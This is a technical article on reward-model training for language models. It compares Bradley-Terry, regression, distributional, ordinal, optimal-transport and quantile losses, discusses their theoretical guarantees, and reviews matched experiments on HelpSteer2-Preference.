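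Training with the Bradley-Terry loss on every vote separately has the same effect as using the KL formula, so the important choice is whether to merge the votes into a majority label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained Bradley-Terry models on majority labels and on all votes, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, ranking accuracy was 66.3% with majority labels and 64.8% with all votes. On HelpSteer2, it was 68.3% and 67.8%. With 500 test pairs per dataset, the standard error is about two points, so neither difference is reliable. Training on all votes did make the scores less confident. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority, the average predicted probability for the chosen answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

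Vote shares are also coarse, since four annotators can produce only five different values. A unanimous vote again gives a 100% label, which sets no limit on the reward gap.

### When people disagree

A reward gap near zero can mean that everyone sees little difference between the answers, or that people see a large difference but disagree about which answer is better. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) makes this objection to the Bradley-Terry loss, which shrinks the gap when people disagree instead of representing the disagreement as uncertainty.

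A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean score μ and a spread s, its standard deviation. If the spreads of answers A and B are independent, the chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. But votes for A or B can't determine the spread by themselves. A difference of 1 between the means with a combined spread of 1 gives A an 84% chance, and so does a difference of 2 with a spread of 2.

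Zhang, Wang and colleagues used graded preferences to distinguish such cases. Their model counts a difference between two random scores as a tie if it lies between −0.5 and 0.5, as slightly better from 0.5 to 1.5, and as significantly better above 1.5. In the example, the smaller spread implies ties in 24% of judgements and "significantly better" for A in 31%, compared with 12% and 60% for the larger spread. Training minimises the KL divergence between the annotators' grades and these predicted probabilities.

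They also trained a classifier that predicts how ratings of one answer are spread over the levels 1 to 5:

L = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k), with the score r = Σ_k k · p_k

Here q_k is the share of annotators who gave rating k and p_k is the predicted share. An answer rated 1, 1, 5 and 5 has the same mean as an answer rated 3 by all four annotators, so squared error has the same target for both, while the classifier has a different target for each.

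The table gives the results on HelpSteer2. Disagreement detection is the chance that the model ranks a disputed pair as more disputed than an undisputed pair, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Loss | Ranking accuracy | Disagreement detection |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Squared error, all ratings | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Gaussian scores, KL to grades | 68.4% | 0.582 |
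| Rating classifier, KL to ratings | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The distributional losses detected disagreement better but had no clear advantage in accuracy, which is unsurprising because accuracy compares only the average scores and ignores the rest of each distribution. An earlier Gaussian method that used only which answer won reached just 57.4%. The newer method uses grades, but it also allows for similar answers getting similar judgements, whereas the earlier method treated the two scores as independent. The grades therefore may not explain the whole improvement.

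### Distributions learned from pairs

A reward model can predict a distribution over ratings even if nobody gave any. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one without a new output layer. It takes the language model's own probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next token and rescales them to add up to 1. The chance that the chosen answer wins is the chance that its rating is higher:

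P(chosen beats rejected) = Σ_s p_c(s) · Σ_{t<s} p_r(t)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer's rating is higher than the rejected answer's, and the average rating serves as the score. For example, suppose the model gives the chosen answer a 5 or a 7 with equal probability and the rejected answer a 5 with probability 1. The probability is 0.5, because only the 7 is higher than 5. The loss is therefore 0.693, even though the average ratings, 6 and 5, are already in the right order.

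The number of levels is fixed, but preference pairs alone don't tie the levels to absolute quality. A model that puts all its probability on 9 for one answer and 8 for the other has the same zero loss as one that puts it all on 2 and 1. An optional extension therefore labels answers as good, normal or bad and pushes their ratings towards 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3, respectively. Developers can add these labels to only part of the data and leave the rest as ordinary pairs.

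### Ordinal likelihoods with learned thresholds

The Gaussian model's boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 are choices made by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues learn the boundaries from the data. Their model places thresholds ζ along the range of possible score gaps, and each grade owns the stretch between two neighbouring thresholds:

P(grade) = σ(ζ_upper − d) − σ(ζ_lower − d)

The loss is −log P(grade). HelpSteer2 has seven grades, from −3 to +3, separated by six thresholds. Suppose the learned thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the reward gap is 2. The three grades favouring the first answer, from weakest to strongest, then have probabilities of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.27. The near-tie grade has a probability of 0.11, and the grades favouring the other answer share the remaining 0.08. If the annotator chose the middle of the three grades favouring the first answer, the loss is 1.04.

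For that grade the loss is lowest at d = 2.25, halfway between its thresholds, so a gap of 4 would be too wide. The strongest grade has no upper threshold, so its loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With only two outcomes and one threshold at zero, the formula reduces to σ(d), which gives the Bradley-Terry loss.

Learning the thresholds does not by itself fix the scale of the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the score gap for every training pair already falls in the correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, and repeating this drives the loss towards zero. They therefore add λ Σζ², a penalty on large thresholds. The developer no longer sets a margin for each grade but must still choose λ.

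The thresholds can also be symmetric, so that "A is much better than B" needs the same gap as "B is much worse than A", which halves the number of thresholds to learn. A second version of the loss drops the probability model and adds a logistic penalty for each threshold, which grows when the gap is on the wrong side of that threshold. How these losses compared with hand-set margins and multipliers varied with the base model and dataset.

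### Optimal transport

KL divergence treats rating levels as unrelated categories. If everyone rated an answer 5, a prediction that puts 90% on 5 and 10% on 4 has the same KL loss as one that puts 90% on 5 and 10% on 1, even though 4 is much closer to 5. Optimal transport instead measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves.

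*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this loss on six categories of helpfulness and harmlessness, with values from 1 for a helpful and harmless answer to −3 for an unhelpful and harmful one. The distance between two categories is the difference between their values. Moving 10% of the probability from a value of 0.5 to −1 contributes 0.15 to the loss, and moving it to −3 contributes 0.35. The score is the average value under the predicted distribution.

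The values have to be chosen carefully. Li and colleagues gave −1 both to unhelpful but harmless answers and to helpful but harmful ones. Their loss does not penalize confusing the two, so it does not train the reward model to tell them apart.

They tested the loss by training language models against the reward. When people chose among answers to prompts from a new dataset, they preferred those from the system trained with the transport loss 29.7% of the time, against 17.8% for cross-entropy on the same categories and 17.0% for Bradley-Terry. However, a language model simulated the crowd judgements used for training. People also preferred answers from a system trained with a closely related transport loss only 21.9% of the time, so details other than the type of loss seem to have mattered a good deal.

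*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal transport to ignore suspect labels. A pointwise loss weights wrong and correct ratings equally, so the network eventually memorizes some errors. The paper's method matches rated examples to the model's predictions by minimizing an objective that combines the distance between the texts with the loss between the rating and the score. It has to match only a set fraction of the data. If nine similar answers are rated 4 and a tenth is rated 0, matching the 0 would raise the objective sharply, so that rating tends to stay unmatched and has no effect on training.

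Pan and colleagues report better results than earlier methods for noisy labels on several benchmarks. They used an automatic tool to estimate the share of wrong labels in five public datasets, and the estimates ranged from 1.4% to 47.8%. These labels are probably not all mistakes, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements they studied. Dropping labels that contradict their neighbours could therefore remove minority opinions along with errors.

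*APLOT* (2025) combines optimal transport with the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss because that loss alone does too little to separate similar answers.

### Quantiles

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the ratings falls. Dorka's reward model predicts several quantiles for each attribute instead of one average. For the quantile τ, the loss is

L = τ · |y − r| if the rating y is at or above the prediction r, and (1 − τ) · |y − r| if it is below

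With τ = 0.9, predicting one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss and predicting one point too high adds 0.1, so the loss is lowest when about 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. Predicting several quantiles approximates the whole distribution without assuming its shape. If each answer has only one merged rating, though, the spread between quantiles comes from differences between similar answers and is a poor measure of how much raters disagree about any one of them.

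A gating network then combines the attributes by taking a weighted average of their quantiles, which can hide a conflict between them. If one attribute's score is certainly 0 and another's is certainly 4, equal weights put every combined quantile at 2.

Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, against 90.8 for ArmoRM, which uses squared error and a language model of the same size. That lead is too small to establish an advantage for quantiles. A Bradley-Terry model of the same size scored 83.6, but the quantile model learned from attribute ratings as well as pairs. In reinforcement learning, a developer can also give extra weight to the low quantiles of the distribution to discourage answers that might be very bad.

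### Three uses of KL divergence

Papers on reward models use KL divergence for three separate purposes, and only one of them fits scores to human judgements.

- **Fitting labels.** KL(label ‖ prediction) compares the annotators' votes or ratings with the reward model's probabilities. Annotators supply the target. The target can also be something other than a verdict on an answer, such as how much each attribute should count.
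- **Staying near a prior.** A variational reward model summarises an answer as a distribution over hidden variables instead of a fixed list of numbers. KL(summary ‖ prior) penalises summaries that differ from a standard distribution chosen in advance, usually a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one variable with mean μ and standard deviation s, the penalty is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²). It limits how much detail about the answer reaches the score, and it involves no human label.
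- **Staying near the starting policy.** KL(policy ‖ starting model) is the penalty with weight β in reinforcement learning. It applies after the reward model is finished and doesn't change the scores. Researchers also use this divergence to measure how hard they have optimised. Zhang, Liu and colleagues calculate it for best-of-n selection as log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 5 at n = 405.

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the order inside the brackets matters. When the model is fitted to labels, the loss is largest where it gives almost no probability to a label annotators chose. The policy penalty is largest where the policy favours answers the starting model would almost never write.

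### What each loss needs and what its scores mean

| Loss | What annotators supply | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | A winner for each pair | The gap gives the odds of winning; the zero point is arbitrary |
| Squared error, one rating | A rating for each answer | The expected rating |
| Squared error, several attributes | A rating per attribute, plus pairs if the weights are learned | A weighted sum of expected ratings |
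| Pointwise cross-entropy | A good or bad label for each answer or step | The log-odds that the answer or step is good |
| KL to vote shares | Several votes on each pair | The gap gives the expected split of votes |
| Gaussian scores, KL to grades | Several graded preferences for each pair | A mean score and a measure of disagreement |
| KL over rating levels | Several ratings for each answer | The average of a predicted spread of ratings |
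| Distribution learned from pairs | A winner for each pair; quality labels are optional | An average rating, anchored only if there are quality labels |
| Ordinal likelihood | A graded preference for each pair | The gap gives the likely grade, using learned thresholds |
| Optimal transport over categories | Several category judgements for each answer | The average of values the developer gave to the categories |
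| Quantile loss | Ratings for each attribute | The average of an estimated distribution of ratings |

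## What theory says about ordering and convergence

Different losses produce scores with different meanings, such as log-odds or expected ratings. These differences don't matter for picking the best of several answers, as long as the scores put the answers in the right order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) calls this requirement order consistency and builds its theory of reward models on it.

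### Order consistency

Let r* be the true quality of an answer and r its learned score. The scores are order consistent if, for any two answers 1 and 2 of different quality,

(r₁ − r₂)(r*₁ − r*₂) > 0

The product is positive only when the better answer has the higher score. Sun and colleagues also apply this condition to answers to different prompts, although best-of-n selection needs it only for answers to the same prompt.

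They also argue that changing the scores without changing their order does not affect the result of optimisation. This is true of best-of-n selection but not of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). If β is 0.05 and two answers start out equally likely, a score gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one about 7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 0.2 makes it about 55 times as likely.

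Several losses lead to the right order. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B and the training data contain many such votes. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by 1.10. For the hinge loss with a margin of 1, the best gap is 1, and for margin squared error with the same margin, it is 0.5. All three gaps are positive, so minimizing any of these losses ranks A first.

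Sun and colleagues propose an alternative that ignores the pairing and trains an ordinary classifier on individual answers, with chosen answers labelled 1 and rejected answers labelled 0. The classifier's score estimates the log-odds that an answer beats a randomly drawn rival. They prove that this score is never lower than the Bradley-Terry score minus a constant, but a lower limit does not guarantee the right order. The order is right if all answers to a prompt are compared with the same mix of rivals, because a stronger answer then wins more often. Otherwise it can be wrong. For example, an answer of strength 4 compared only with rivals of strength 8 wins a third of the time, while an answer of strength 2 compared only with rivals of strength 1 wins two thirds of the time. The classifier would score the weaker answer higher, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss accounts for the rival's strength.

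Annotators also make mistakes. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator's chance of picking the better answer rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the difference in quality grows. They prove that a model which almost always agrees with the annotators' labels will probably also agree with the true order. The theorem requires agreement with the labels on more than 85% of pairs, and no model can expect to agree with them more often than the annotators are right. It therefore doesn't cover either case in the paper's worked example, where annotators are right on 67.5% of pairs, or on 84.3% when they are more skilled or the answers differ more.

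If annotators are right more often than wrong on every kind of pair, the order that agrees with the most labels is the true one, provided there are enough labels to reveal the majority view on each kind.

### Learning from one comparison per answer

The Bradley-Terry model is easiest to justify when each item takes part in many comparisons. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, which collected 1.7 million human comparisons of answers from 130 language models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A preference dataset usually compares each answer only once, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating N unrelated scores would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

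Reward models avoid this problem because they compute every score by applying the same weights to a hidden state, so comparing two poems also provides information about similar ones. The question becomes whether the network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows.

Sun and colleagues measure the remaining error with the truncated KL risk:

R_B = average of Σ_k p_k · min(B, log(p_k / p̂_k))

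Here p_k is the true probability of choice k, p̂_k is the predicted one, and the sum covers the two possible choices. The cap B keeps one overconfident prediction from dominating the average. Suppose annotators are evenly split and the model gives one of the choices a probability of one in a million. The ordinary KL divergence is then 6.21, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With B = 2, the truncated version is 0.65.

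Their theorem says that R_B is at most a constant times B · L · φ · log²(n), where L is the number of layers in the network and

φ is proportional to n^(−(1+α)H / ((1+α)H + D))

This limit falls to zero as n grows, under the following assumptions:

- The Bradley-Terry model correctly describes the annotators.
- The true reward is a smooth function of a fixed, known list of D numbers that describes the prompt and answer. H measures how smooth the function is.
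- Near-certain choices are rare. The chance that a choice has a true probability below t is at most a constant times t^α, with α between 0 and 1.
- The network that turns the D numbers into a score has bounded weights, most of them zero, and a depth and width that suit the number of comparisons.
- Training ends close to the lowest loss that such a network can reach.

The second assumption usually fails in practice, because developers usually train the whole language model, which changes the hidden states too. The rate also depends heavily on D. With H = 2 and α = 1, halving φ requires about 11 times as many comparisons when D is 10, and more than 10⁷⁵ times as many when D is 1,000. Real hidden states probably vary along far fewer directions than their length suggests, but the theorem does not use this. It guarantees that the predictions eventually become accurate, but it is little help in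 estimating how much data a developer needs.

Accurate probabilities also don't always mean accurate scores. Raising a predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.51 widens the gap between the two answers' scores by 0.04, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 widens the gap by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare answers of fairly similar quality, but they also assume that annotators make the most mistakes on such pairs. They separately recommend comparing answers to different prompts, because under certain conditions this widens the average difference in quality and makes the labels more reliable. The theory does not show how to balance the two recommendations.

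### Squared error and the order of answers

Regression theory usually concerns the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the predicted score and the true one. Zhang and colleagues, who train ranking and attribute outputs on one shared network, state a lemma that links it to preferences:

average |P − P*| ≤ ¼ √(2 · MSE)

P is the predicted probability that one answer beats the other, and P* is the true probability. The paper uses the lemma to argue that joint training, which lowers the MSE in its theory, also improves predicted preferences.

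The proof starts from the slope of the logistic function, which is never steeper than ¼. The error in the probability is therefore at most a quarter of the error in the gap. Next, the proof limits the gap error to √(2 · MSE) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products. This step has a hole in it. If e_A and e_B are the errors in the two scores, then

average of (e_A − e_B)² = 2 · MSE − 2 · average of (e_A · e_B)

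The limit follows only if the last average is zero or positive, a condition missing from the proof. If one score is too high by e and the other too low by e, the gap error is 2e, which is larger than √2 · e. The limit ½ √MSE holds for any errors and is about 41% higher than the lemma's.

Errors in the two scores can cancel or add up, depending on what the network gets wrong. If its estimate of how well a language model usually answers a prompt is off, both scores are wrong in the same direction and the gap between them changes little. If it can't distinguish a correct program from a copy with one bug, it gives both a middling score, too low for the correct program and too high for the buggy one, so the errors add up. The lemma is therefore least reliable for pairs of similar answers that differ in quality.

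The table applies both limits to single pairs.

| True scores | Predicted scores | MSE | Predicted order | Error in probability | Limit in the lemma | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and 3.1 | 3.1 and 3.0 | 0.01 | Wrong | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| 4.0 and 2.0 | 3.0 and 3.0 | 1.00 | Tie | 0.381 | 0.354 | 0.500 |
| 3.0 and 3.1 | 5.0 and 5.1 | 4.00 | Right | 0 | 0.707 | 1.000 |

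Even the corrected limit concerns probabilities and does not guarantee the correct order. If two answers' true scores differ by 0.1, swapping them gives an MSE of only 0.01 but ranks the worse answer first, while adding 2 to both gives an MSE of 4 and keeps the order correct. Because the Bradley-Terry loss does not change when a constant is added to all scores, the MSE of a model trained with it is meaningful only after such shifts are removed.

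The order is safe when the true gap is larger than the errors can overturn. If every score is within 0.4 of the truth, any pair with a true gap above 0.8 is in the right order. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, turn this idea into a theorem about regret, the average quality lost when the reward model picks an answer other than the best one. They remove shifts by making the scores for each prompt add up to zero, and prove that

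regret ≤ constant · MSE^(1/(3 − 2c))

The number c, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how clear people's preferences are. A higher c means fewer prompts where the best answer only narrowly beats another. Reducing the MSE by a factor of 100 lowers the upper bound on regret by a factor of about 4.6 when c is near 0, 10 when c is 0.5, and close to 100 when c is close to 1. The bound holds for any way of estimating the scores, so it applies to both ranking and regression losses.

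A simulation by Luo and colleagues supports the idea that clear preferences reduce regret. They made the outcomes of 10% to 80% of the training pairs nearly random, with win probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret on clean test data rose with the share of these pairs. The simulation had only two possible answers and inputs of ten numbers, so it illustrates the theorem more than it tests real reward models.

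### Curvature and the speed of convergence

Curvature is the rate at which the slope of a loss changes. Near a minimum it determines how quickly small steps remove the remaining error. For squared error, (r − y)², the curvature is 2 everywhere. For the Bradley-Terry loss it is

σ(d)(1 − σ(d))

which is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.045 at a gap of 3 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6.

In a simplified case, training adjusts a score or the gap between two scores directly, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step on the squared error then removes a fifth of the remaining error, so 21 steps bring it below 1% of its initial value. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a gap that starts at 0 puts the two responses in the correct order after one step, but it takes 84 steps to reach 2, about 575 to reach 4 and about 4,080 to reach 6.

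Training data are called separable if some setting of the weights ranks every pair correctly. In that case, no finite reward gap minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, so the gaps keep growing, more and more slowly, until training stops.

When votes are divided, the loss has its minimum at a finite reward difference, but training converges more slowly as the votes become more lopsided. The curvature at the minimum is q(1 − q), where q is the share of votes for the first answer, so it is 0.19 for a 75% share and 0.0099 for a 99% share. With a learning rate of 1, removing 99% of a small remaining error takes about 22 steps at a 75% share and about 460 at a 99% share.

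Regression does not always train faster. In the same simple setting, squared error diverges at learning rates above 1, while the Bradley-Terry loss with divided votes is stable at rates up to 8 because its curvature never exceeds ¼. Which loss does better at a shared learning rate can therefore depend on the rate. These limits do not carry over directly to a network, where the curvature also depends on the hidden states and common optimisers rescale each step. Squared error still has a finite target for every rating, however, and the Bradley-Terry loss still has no finite target for a pair with a unanimous label.

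Low curvature also makes wide gaps hard to estimate from limited data, because errors in them barely change the average loss. Overestimating the gap by 2 raises the average loss 0.434 above its minimum when the true gap is 0, but only 0.003 above it when the true gap is 6.

The error bound that Luo and colleagues prove for the scores has the same dependence. It is proportional to κ₀/κ₂, where κ₀ is the highest loss and κ₂ the lowest curvature within the range of true gaps. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the ratio is about 7 if the gaps go up to 1 and about 750 if they go up to 5. These are worst-case figures, and most pairs in a dataset may have much narrower gaps. The proof also assumes a known annotator model, a bounded reward, and a fixed set of possible answers with enough comparisons between them. Preference datasets rarely meet the last condition because almost every answer is new.

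### The distance between two answers

In a real reward model the gap changes only through shared weights. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of a Bradley-Terry update therefore depends on more than how wrong the prediction is. For the weights of the linear head,

size of gradient = (1 − σ(d)) · ‖h_c − h_r‖

where ‖h_c − h_r‖ is the straight-line distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose one pair is in the wrong order, with d = −3, and its hidden states are 0.5 apart. Another pair is in the right order, with d = 3, and its hidden states are 10 apart. The gradients are 0.476 and 0.474, so the model's serious mistake has no more influence on the head than a pair it already ranks correctly.

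The effect on the gap is stronger still, because the head also computes the gap from the difference between the hidden states. If those states stay fixed, one step on a pair widens its gap by

η (1 − σ(d)) ‖h_c − h_r‖²

A pair whose hidden states are ten times closer together thus gains a hundredth as much.

For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the gradient, proportional to the distance, and they have to assume that answers with similar hidden states respond similarly when the network's weights change. A large distance therefore need not produce a large gradient. In their measurements, however, the gradient did grow with the distance among pairs with nearly the same score gap. In RewardBench, the Reasoning pairs had both the shortest average distance and the smallest average gradient, which is plausible because a correct program and a faulty copy can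 share nearly all their text.

They propose NormBT, a version of the loss that gives close pairs more weight:

L = −(μ / ‖h_c − h_r‖) · log σ(d)

Here μ is a running average of the distance, which keeps the typical weight near 1. Gradients don't flow through the weight, so training can't lower the loss by moving the hidden states apart. For the head's parameters, the gradient then depends only on the prediction error and μ. The gap still grows more slowly for a close pair than for a distant one, because the change in the gap contains the squared distance and the formula divides by the distance only once.

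Xie and colleagues trained models with 2 and 3 billion parameters on two datasets of 80,000 pairs. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, NormBT improved accuracy on Reasoning by 3.3 to 7.6 points over the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and the overall RewardBench score by 1 to 2 points. The gains were largest among pairs with a short distance, as the theory predicts. Accuracy fell slightly in some other categories, such as Chat, where it dropped from 86.0% to 83.8% in one combination.

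Other results suggest that distance is only part of the explanation. With the 2-billion-parameter model and one of the datasets, capping large gradients raised accuracy on Reasoning from 75.4% to 78.0%. NormBT raised it to 80.7%, so capping alone achieved about half of that improvement. Without the running average, NormBT's overall score fell to 67.8, compared with 72.3 for the plain loss, so the overall scale of the updates matters too.

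Giving close pairs more weight also isn't always desirable. Two answers may have similar hidden states because one contains a subtle but decisive error, or because they are equally good and the annotator chose almost at random. NormBT gives both kinds of pair more weight, so it depends on carefully selected data.

Squared error on ratings has a similar weakness, which follows from the same algebra. If e_c and e_r are the errors in the two scores, the gradient for the head is twice

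e_c h_c + e_r h_r = ½(e_c + e_r)(h_c + h_r) + ½(e_c − e_r)(h_c − h_r)

The term with h_c − h_r trains the gap between the two scores and shrinks as the answers become more similar, just as it does under the Bradley-Terry loss. The term with h_c + h_r trains the average score and does not shrink. For two nearly identical answers, regression therefore corrects the average score much faster than the gap. Switching from ranking to regression does not by itself help a reward model detect a single wrong line of code.

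### Disagreement, finite data and large networks

Order consistency presupposes a single true order. If annotators value different things, two losses can lead to opposite orders even with unlimited data. Suppose three annotators rate answer A at 4 and answer B at 3, while two others rate A at 0 and B at 4. Three out of five prefer A, so the Bradley-Terry loss puts A first with a gap of 0.41. The mean ratings are 2.4 for A and 3.4 for B, so squared error puts B first. Neither result is a training error, because the Bradley-Terry loss follows the majority while squared error also reflects how strongly the minority disagrees. Developers have to decide which they want.

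A majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No loss can make a reward model reproduce such a cycle, because a single score per answer always produces a consistent ranking.

With limited data, network size also matters. In another simulation, Luo and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers, each 4 to 4,096 units wide, on 16,384 comparisons. Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose once they were too large, although a wide range of sizes did almost equally well. These networks were trained from scratch and had at most about 20 million parameters. A reward model built on a language model has billions of parameters and starts with hidden states that already encode a great deal about text, so we can learn little about its best size from this simulation.

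The HelpSteer2-Preference data illustrate how much freedom such a model has. The Llama model trained on them has a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, more than the 6,766 training pairs. If the differences between the pairs' hidden states are linearly independent, the linear head alone can give every pair any reward gap. It could rank all the pairs correctly, match any set of margins or reproduce every labelling mistake. Training the rest of the network adds more freedom.

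How well the model ranks new answers therefore depends on the pretrained hidden states, the optimiser and when training stops, and the lowest training loss doesn't determine it. Sun and colleagues assume that training comes close to the lowest loss, and Luo and colleagues leave optimisation out of their analysis. Neither theory can predict which loss will produce better rankings of new answers after one pass through such a dataset, which takes about a hundred steps.

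## Experiments that match the data for ranking and regression

Most datasets contain either comparisons or ratings, but not both. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has more than 160,000 pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, but no ratings, while HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, has only ratings. If a regression model trained on one dataset outperforms a ranking model trained on the other, the reason could be the prompts, the answers, the annotators or the loss.

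The data alone can make a large difference to a reward model's score. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 both contain ratings of the same five attributes, but HelpSteer had one annotator per answer and HelpSteer2 had three to five. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results in which 70-billion-parameter Llama models trained on HelpSteer scored below 60% on the Chat Hard category of RewardBench, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%.

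How the models compare also depends on who labelled the test data. In the Chat Hard category, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 91.4 and the best model from Wang and colleagues scored 85.7. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts labelled by people, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4, possibly because its training data included GPT-4 judgements.

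Developers can turn ratings into pairs by labeling the higher-rated answer as chosen, but this may put the ranking loss at a disadvantage. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models trained on such pairs performed comparatively poorly. They suspect that people who rate answers one at a time don't look for the small differences that a comparison would reveal.

### The same answers, rated and compared

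HelpSteer2-Preference removes most of these differences, because the same annotators rated both answers to a prompt and then compared them. Wang and colleagues trained regression models on the ratings and Bradley-Terry models on the 6,766 training pairs, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tried three learning rates for each method and published the result for the best rate.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
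|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
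| Regression, then Bradley-Terry with margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The best regression model scored 93.0, and the best ranking model not initialized from a regression model scored 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither the label format nor the training method matters much, as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. For preference pairs, that information includes the strength of the preference as well as its direction.

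The 0.3-point difference is well within sampling error, so the first half of this conclusion is reasonable for these models. The second half has less support, because the way a loss uses extra label information seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses it. Scaling the loss by preference strength beat the plain loss by 1.2 points, but the margin loss uses the same strengths and did no better than the plain loss. Regression on five attributes uses more label information than regression on helpfulness alone, and it scored lower.

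The overall scores also hide differences between categories. The plain Bradley-Terry model tied for last place overall and had the lowest Safety score, but it had the highest Reasoning score in the table. A developer who cares mostly about code and mathematics could therefore prefer it.

### How well matched the experiment was

The regression and ranking models were trained on answers from the same collection, but the regression models processed more of them. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two answers each, and the regression models trained on it for two epochs, processing roughly 40,000 answers counting repeats. Wang and colleagues removed disputed comparisons and near-ties from the ranking data, then trained the ranking models for one epoch on the remaining pairs, which contained roughly 13,500 answers. The reported compute has about the same ratio, with 24 node-hours for regression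 and 8 for Bradley-Terry.

When Wang and colleagues trained the ranking models for a second epoch, the models overfit, with much higher validation loss and lower RewardBench scores, so the extra epoch would not have made the comparison fairer. The best learning rate for the plain Bradley-Terry loss was the highest of the three they tried, so a wider search might have improved its results.

They also used RewardBench to choose which models to report. For each run they tested the last checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and the three with the lowest validation loss, and kept the best score. For the five-attribute model they also searched for the attribute weights that gave the highest RewardBench score, trying about four million combinations of values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This search should have favoured the five-attribute model, so its lower score is stronger evidence that it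 is the weaker model. But all the scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be on a test that wasn't used for selection.

Another retraining run gives a rough idea of how much these scores vary. The maintainers of RewardBench pointed out that 42 prompts in the dataset shared a run of seven words with a test prompt, often just a common opening such as "I want you to act as a novelist". Wang and colleagues removed those prompts and retrained the model that had scored 93.7, and the new model scored 93.3. The 0.4-point drop is larger than the difference between their best regression model and their best ranking model that did not start from a regression model, though they describe 93.7 and 93.3 as not very different.

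The most important limit is that the labels changed along with the loss. The regression models learned from ratings and the ranking models from comparisons, so better labels could have made up for a weaker loss. *RLBFF* (2025), which trains reward models on yes-or-no judgements, has the same limit. Its Bradley-Terry baseline uses the same prompts and answers as its other models, but the label still changes along with the loss. In a version with a single criterion, helpfulness, an answer counts as a "yes" if all three annotators found it mostly or perfectly helpful, and as a "no" if they found it slightly helpful or not helpful.

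### What the regression start adds

The highest scores came from training in two stages. Wang and colleagues first trained a regression model on helpfulness ratings, then continued training the same network with a ranking loss on preference pairs. Starting from the regression model raised scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points for all three ranking losses, but only the scaled loss produced a higher score than the regression model alone.

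The improvement might come from using two losses or from learning two sets of labels. The following table compares several versions of the two-stage training, all with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss.

| First stage | Second stage | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ranking on preferences | 92.7 |
| Regression on ratings | None | 93.0 |
| Regression on ratings | Ranking on preferences | 93.7 |
| Regression on ratings | Ranking on pairs made from the ratings | 92.9 |
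| Regression on ratings | Ranking on preferences, with disputed pairs kept | 92.7 |
| Regression on ratings | As above, using every annotator's label | 92.3 |
| Ranking on preferences | Regression on ratings | 92.2 |

The model in the fourth row went through both stages and both losses, but the pairs in its second stage came from the helpfulness ratings, so that stage added no new human judgements. It scored 92.9, about the same as after regression alone, so neither the ranking loss nor the additional training helped by itself. With real preferences in the second stage, the score rose to 93.7, which suggests that the extra labels caused the improvement.

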